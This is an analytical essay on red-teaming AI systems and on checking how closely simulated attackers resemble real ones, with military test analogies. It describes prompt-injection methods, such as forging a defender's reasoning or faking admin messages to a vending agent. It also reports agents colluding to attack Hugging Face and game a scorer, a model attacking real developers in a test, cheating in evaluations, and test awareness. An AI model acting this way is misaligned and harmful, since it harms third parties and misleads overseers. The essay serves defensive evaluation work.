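In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a few tricks. OpenAI then added more defenders with different strengths, which encouraged the attacker to look for each one's weaknesses. An earlier team had dealt with the same problem by rewarding variety directly.

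Early in training, GPT-Red tried simple commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it learned to write text that looked like the defender's own private reasoning, and the defender sometimes acted on this text as if it had reached the conclusion itself. According to OpenAI's July announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), this kind of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

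### How GPT-Red compares with people

OpenAI rebuilt scenarios from the Gray Swan competition and compared GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 with those of human attackers. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, and the human attackers in 13%.

Part of this lead probably comes from practicing on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training in attacking, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test attacks on the defender first, and GPT-Red did better still. The human competitors could also see how a model responded before submitting an attack, but they were free to spread their efforts over 13 models. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

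GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on, then sent the real agent a message with fake data that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. GPT-Red got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. This is stronger evidence than a simulated test because the attack worked on a live system that GPT-Red didn't fully know, although an ordinary thief would have had to build the simulation first.

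The next table compares GPT-Red with a stranger who emails the office assistant.

| | GPT-Red | Stranger sending an email |
|---|---|---|
| What it can change | One tool result or a few files | The email |
| The user's request | Usually sees the latest message | Has to guess |
| Practice | A limited number of tries on the target model | Possible on a private account, if the stranger knows which model to use |
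| Feedback | Sometimes everything the defender did, often word probabilities | Often none |
| Safeguards outside the model | Absent when OpenAI reran the competition | Filters, requests for approval, account bans |
| Other routes | None | Phone calls, stolen passwords, bribery |

GPT-Red therefore has more information than the stranger but fewer ways to attack. Wallace and colleagues accept that the rerun of the competition gives higher success rates than real attackers would achieve, because it left out the safeguards around the model. This comparison holds only for attackers who use the same route as in the rerun.

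### Did training against GPT-Red make GPT-5.6 safer?

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the results depend heavily on which attacks it then faced.

| Attack | Result against GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attack is part of the chat itself | 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-Red in the rebuilt competition | Under 4% succeeded |
| Human attacks from the competition | None succeeded, after a person corrected one grading error |
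| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | The model did the right thing in between just over 50% and 89% of cases |

(Wallace and colleagues note that ambiguous cases and grading mistakes keep some of these scores below 100%.)

The 0.05% figure measures how well the model resists an attacker whose methods it has practised against. KataGo also did well against familiar attackers but often lost to a new one. The human attacks are less familiar to the model, but they are static. In an outside test on Gray Swan's newer benchmark, however, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest attack success rate of the six models compared.

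The improvement over earlier OpenAI models still looks real, since it appears in every test OpenAI reported, including tasks the model had not trained on. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of the stronger injections still succeed, which could matter to a company whose assistant reads a lot of email.

### The likely attacker or the strongest one?

GPT-Red is close to the strongest attacker that OpenAI can build. Some researchers think testers should pay more attention to what real attackers do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics, while researchers concentrate on sophisticated ones. A gradient shows how small changes to an input would change a model's output, and calculating it normally requires access to the inside of the model.

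According to Apruzzese's slides, the team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found no real incident in which anyone had used gradients. They then asked a security company for data from a working detector of phishing websites, which had given uncertain results for 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that the researchers examined 100 suspicious pages by hand. Their creators had used tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

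Microsoft's testers likewise found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. They also saw handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely on internet forums than the odd character strings that gradient methods produce. In computer network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites a lack of concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients to avoid detection.

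This is good evidence about common attacks but weaker evidence about rare ones. The phishing samples were pages that the detector had trouble classifying. A very successful attack might have led the detector to classify a page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would not have been in the sample. Incident databases also miss attacks that nobody noticed.

Attackers can also work without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker could make random changes to a file, keep the best one and repeat. GPT-Red doesn't need the defender's gradients either. It writes a message, looks at the reply and tries again, much as a patient human would. An attack can therefore be both simple and strong, and a criminal with a capable AI model could carry one out.

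The choice of simulated attacker can determine which defence a company buys. Suppose the company with the email assistant can afford only one of two defences. A filter blocks messages that look like known injections. An approval rule makes an employee confirm each unusual action, although busy employees sometimes confirm without reading. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Share of attacks | Success against filter | Success against approval rule | Damage per success |
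|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk scammer | 95% | 1% | 3% | $1,000 |
| Fraud gang | 4.5% | 20% | 8% | $50,000 |
| Intelligence service | 0.5% | 90% | 30% | $1 million |
| **Frequency-weighted rate** | | **2.3%** | **3.4%** | |
| **Worst-case rate** | | **90%** | **30%** | |

The frequency-weighted rate is the average of the attackers' success rates, weighted by each attacker's share of attacks. For the filter, this is 0.95 × 1% + 0.045 × 20% + 0.005 × 90%, or 2.3%. The filter is better by this measure, but the approval rule is much better by the worst-case rate.

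Neither rate measures damage. Over 1,000 attacks, the filter would allow about $5.0 million of damage and the approval rule about $1.7 million. Most of the difference comes from the five attacks by the intelligence service. The company should therefore choose the approval rule, even though more attacks would succeed against it.

Each group's share of attacks can also change. If fraud gangs made up more than about 12% of attacks, with fewer bulk scammers, the approval rule would also do better on the frequency-weighted rate. That could happen quickly if someone posted a gang's method on a forum and the scammers copied it. A red team that tests only last year's common attacks would notice the change too late.

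A worst-case rate can be calculated without guessing how common each attacker is, which few companies know. But it counts only the strongest attacker. If a third defence cut the intelligence service's success rate from 30% to 29% but let half of the scammers in, it would still rank first. By the figures above, it would add about $450,000 of damage from scammers and save only $50,000.

A red team should report the success rate for each attacker separately. It makes sense to test the likely attackers first, because they will certainly come and their attacks take few resources to run. For harm that the company couldn't undo, such as the loss of its most valuable secrets, the team should judge whether the defence is good enough by how it performs against the strongest attacker. Gradient attacks seldom deserve much of the budget for a product like this one, since an outsider couldn't carry them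 out.

### What a trial with novices can show

Some threat models concern a user who wants dangerous help from an AI system, so testers also need to know whether the user could act on the answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

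The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Nobody gave them a laboratory protocol or told them which materials to choose.

| | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
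| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the one for cell culture came close. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial therefore can't rule out a slight hindrance or a doubling. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so it could have missed an important effect.

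The result is still useful, because models like these had outperformed experts on written biology tests. A red team that relied on such tests might have expected novices with AI to do far better than those without it. But people struggled to get accurate answers for one task because the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

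The trial's attacker was a novice, usually an undergraduate, who had eight weeks and no human help. The models ran without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, which favoured this attacker. But a real attacker might have advantages the novice lacked, such as help from an experienced friend, a year to work, or enough training in biology to recognise a wrong DNA sequence and ask again.

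The models matter as much as the people. If later models make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, they remove one of the obstacles that held the novices back in 2025. A developer who cites the trial as evidence that a model released in late 2026 is safe would be assuming that the obstacle remains.

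## How can anyone check that a simulated attacker resembles the real one?

Whoever designs a simulated attacker has to decide how much money, skill and patience it gets, and may decide wrongly. There are four ways to check:

1. Compare the stand-in with intelligence about the real attacker.
2. Compare its methods with those recorded in real incidents.
3. Compare the test's prediction with what later happens in the field.
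4. Find out whether the defender can tell the test from the real thing.

### Intelligence about the real attacker

In Pentagon weapons tests, a threat representation is anything that stands in for an enemy weapon, such as an aircraft, a radar or a piece of software. Testers validate it by comparing it with what intelligence agencies know about the real weapon and judging whether the differences matter for that test. For example, a target drone that flies at the right speed but has an engine that runs too cool might be fine for testing a radar-guided missile, but not a heat-seeking one.

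Two large air combat trials held in Nevada in 1977, AIMVAL and ACEVAL, show how much this comparison can leave out. *The Coming Close Air Support Fly-Off* (Fino, 2017) explains that in 1975 Congress balked at paying for three different short-range missiles and ordered AIMVAL to find the best design. Pentagon officials added ACEVAL because they didn't know whether a new F-15 or F-14 was worth two, three or four Soviet MiG-21s.

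In AIMVAL, American aggressor pilots played the Soviets in F-5Es, which performed much like the MiG-21. Their simulated missile represented what the Soviets might have by 1985 and was based on the newest American Sidewinder, which could hit a target from any direction, including head-on. Testers could compare the aircraft with a real MiG, but the missile was a guess about the future. By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had begun to field the MiG-29, whose pilots could aim missiles to the side with a helmet sight, an ability only the American side had in AIMVAL.

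Even a perfect copy of a Soviet fighter would have had to fight under artificial conditions.

| Condition of the trials | What it excluded |
|---|---|
| The tracking system covered an area only 30 miles across | Long-range fights |
| F-14 and F-15 pilots had to see and identify a target before firing | Most of the benefit of their long-range radars and missiles |
| No fighting below 5,000 feet | Low-altitude fights, which had been common over Vietnam |
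| Computers treated a hit on an F-14 or F-15 like a hit on the older F-4 | Any improvement in surviving a hit |
| No real missiles | Smoke trails that could warn a pilot |

The Navy partly got around the identification rule by fitting its F-14s with a television sight, over the Air Force's objections. Comparing an F-5E with a MiG-21 would not reveal any of these limits, so testers have to check the conditions of the fight as well as the aircraft. Unrealistic conditions were a common problem at the time. GAO's *How Well Do The Military Services Perform Jointly In Combat?* reviewed 13 joint tests completed between 1972 and 1981 and listed unrealistic conditions among the main threats to useful results.

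### Methods recorded in real incidents

A red team can also compare its methods with records of real attacks. It shouldn't check the simulated attacker against the same incidents used to design it, because the two would be bound to match. It could instead design the attacker from last year's incidents and count how many of this year's incidents involved methods the attacker uses.

A company's records omit the attacks it failed to detect, so a red team that matches those records may be too crude. Suppose half of the attacks on a company are crude and half are stealthy, and the company detects 80% of the crude ones and 10% of the stealthy ones. About 89% of the recorded attacks will be crude, so a red team that matched the records exactly would use stealthy methods in only one test in nine.

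Searches can miss incidents even when a company has recorded everything. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January. Staff found these transcripts in August while collecting files for outside investigators. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but both searches relied on AI, so they could have missed the same incidents. Victims of ordinary attackers rarely have such complete records to search.

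### Predictions and later events

A prediction that fails in the field is strong evidence that something in the test was unrealistic, as with the Sparrow missile over Vietnam. This check is harder to use when people disagree about what the test predicted.

ACEVAL produced such a disagreement. One analyst summed up its main finding as a rule that the two sides' losses became more equal as more fighters took part. A group of Pentagon insiders known as the Reformers took this as an argument for cheap aircraft. An F-15 cost as much as four F-5s, so at equal losses the F-5 would be a much better buy. Others concluded that American fighters needed better missiles and radars to avoid close fights. One general thought the trials supported increasing both quality and quantity.

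The Air Force's Tactical Air Command warned in its final report that the results did not apply directly to real air combat. A 1981 internal Pentagon report called both trials "badly flawed". According to Fino, one analyst later concluded that numbers and other easily counted factors explained only about 10% to 20% of the variation in results, and that human factors mattered far more.

The trials involved almost 5,900 sorties and cost about $150 million. During the trials, an Air Force general warned that so many repetitions would tempt people to take the results at face value. Repetition reduces the effect of luck, but not of a rule that applies to every fight. The officials were reluctant to change the rules partway through, in case Congress accused them of manipulating the outcome.

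No war properly tested the prediction, because the F-15 never had to fight large numbers of Soviet fighters over Europe. In the wars it did fight, the US Air Force shot down far more aircraft than it lost, but its opponents were weaker and its pilots did not have to fight inside a 30-mile circle. The Reformers could still say their case was untested.

The trials were more useful as training. In early ACEVAL fights, four F-15 pilots needed more than 100 radio calls to divide up their targets, and the pilots worked out faster methods that F-15 squadrons later adopted. The Air Force also learned how dangerous a simple fighter with a good missile could be at close range, and put more effort into long-range weapons.

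AI developers can check some predictions much sooner. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes a method that OpenAI tried on GPT-5.4. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. They used these replies to predict how often the model would misbehave in 20 ways, and finalized the predictions before looking at how often it did so in real use.

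Across several releases, the method's predictions were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions based on a set of difficult prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because they had caused trouble before, were correct in only 7 of 13. Such prompts are closer to what a red team uses, and this result suggests they are better for finding flaws than for predicting how common the flaws will be.

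The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, rather than from changes in what users asked. Overall, the method did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but it was better at spotting large changes.

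This kind of check is harder for attacks. Developers can count only the successful attacks they notice, and they usually try to fix a flaw before release, so they can't test the original prediction. If a disaster might happen once in ten years, they also can't wait to see whether the prediction was right.

### Can the defender tell that it's a test?

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. A mock attack on a nuclear plant has a similar problem if the guards know when it will begin.

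In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Such an evaluation tests whether a model does what people intend when it has a chance to do something else.

A model can consider the possibility without believing it or acting on it. We also need to know how often it has the same suspicion in real use. If it did in 90% of real conversations, someone who used that suspicion to sort an equal mix of tests and real conversations would be right only 53% of the time. If the rate in real conversations were only 5%, they would be right 95.5% of the time.

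If a model often suspects that it is being tested, the tests also provide little evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't. Good behaviour in all of 1,000 tests normally suggests that the model would misbehave in less than about 0.3% of similar situations. But if it suspected a test in 960 of them, the remaining 40 are compatible with a true misbehaviour rate of up to about 7%. Even in those 40, the model may have suspected a test without saying so.

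Different ways of measuring awareness give very different figures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29% of transcripts, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test. In 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The blogger cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because a developer could accept a model that always suspects a test but behaves the same regardless.

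Asking the model directly also has a drawback, because a question about tests may itself make the model suspect that it is being tested, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out. Researchers can avoid the question by examining the model's internal activity, but they then have to interpret what they see.

### Making tests more realistic

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried to make tests harder for AI models to recognise. They started with Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays the users and software around the model under test. Without enough guidance, the model running the test could invent suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results, so the researchers copied the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

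Models then compared pairs of transcripts, one from AISI staff using Claude Code for real work and one from a simulation of similar work, and had to identify the simulation. Most did no better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the models could still tell a simulation from real work when it included an opportunity to sabotage safety research.

A test can therefore look artificial because of its surroundings or because of its task. Better tools and more believable users can make the surroundings more realistic, but they can't do much about a task that a model would hardly ever get in real use, and many of the most dangerous situations involve such tasks. If one did come up in real use, however, it might make the model just as suspicious, and the test would still be a fair guide to how the model behaves.

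The model running a Petri test can go back and try a different approach when the other model becomes suspicious. If testers count only the final version of each conversation, they miss any suspicion in earlier versions. Souly and colleagues therefore recorded suspicion in the final version, in any version, and as an average over all versions.

OpenAI's method of restarting real conversations avoids many of these signs, and Williams and colleagues found that its rates of test awareness were close to those in real use. But few ordinary conversations contain a skilled attack, so a red team that needs one has to add it, which may make the conversation look like a test again.

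### When a model thinks real people are part of the test

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real targets as simulated. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a project run by real software developers. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning that the website it was using was probably "genuinely real". The model still seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise.

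*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to dismiss this as confusion caused by the test. When the researchers recreated the exercise in a simulation, the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

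### Agents that studied their own test

Models can respond to how a test is scored as well as to how realistic it is. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent proves success by finding a secret string called a flag. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately shared information on a message board they had set up. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

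METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then sent investigators to OpenAI for six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Greenblatt explains in a summary that the agents found a general way to cheat within about four hours. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject flags obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to make it accept their results. The investigators found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked.

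The agents were playing attackers, but their aims were very different from a criminal's. A thief would have wanted Hugging Face's data or money and would not have cared how ExploitGym awarded points. The attack and the agents' skill were real, but a developer who used their behaviour to predict a criminal's targets would be badly misled.

Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some of the tasks were impossible, which gave agents a reason to look for another way to score. Models have cheated in other tests too. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of AISI's runs. Counting those runs as successes may overstate how well a model can attack, so testers need to check how it completed each task.

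### What a red-team report should disclose

Readers can't run these checks without details of the test. The table gives an invented example for the company with the AI email assistant.

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| The attacker, and the evidence behind it | A fraud gang, based on 14 incidents in the past year |
| Known differences from the real attacker, and their likely effect | Testers knew the names of the assistant's tools, which probably made attacks more successful |
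| Rules and special conditions | No phone calls; email filter switched off |
| Every attempt, including failures | 240 emails in two weeks, of which 12 succeeded (5%) |
| How the team scored the results | A program checked the log of sent messages; a person reviewed 50 results and corrected two |
| Signs that the defender suspected a test | Suspicion in 60 runs, with one successful attack; no sign of it in 180, with 11 successful attacks |
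| A prediction that someone can check later | With the filter off, 3% to 10% of similar emails will succeed over the next six months |
| Who paid, who set the limits, and what is missing | The company paid and chose the volunteers; the report omits the wording of the attacks |

Attacks succeeded in 5% of runs overall, but in 1.7% of those where the assistant suspected a test and 6.1% of the others. If real attacks seldom make the assistant suspicious, 6.1% may be the better estimate of their success rate. But the assistant may have become suspicious because those emails were clumsy, so the team should publish both figures and describe how the emails differed.

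METR's investigation is a good example of how to disclose limits. Wijk and colleagues state which dates they mostly looked at and what OpenAI removed from their report. Greenblatt adds that OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, that the agreement ruled out questions about the company's safeguards, and that METR took no payment. The investigators also admitted that they had relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyse the transcripts. This was a serious weakness, as they were not confident that they would have noticed if its analysis had been deceptive.

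Publishing everything could help real attackers. A red team can give the sensitive details privately to a regulator or an independent reviewer, and list in the public report what it has left out and who has seen it.
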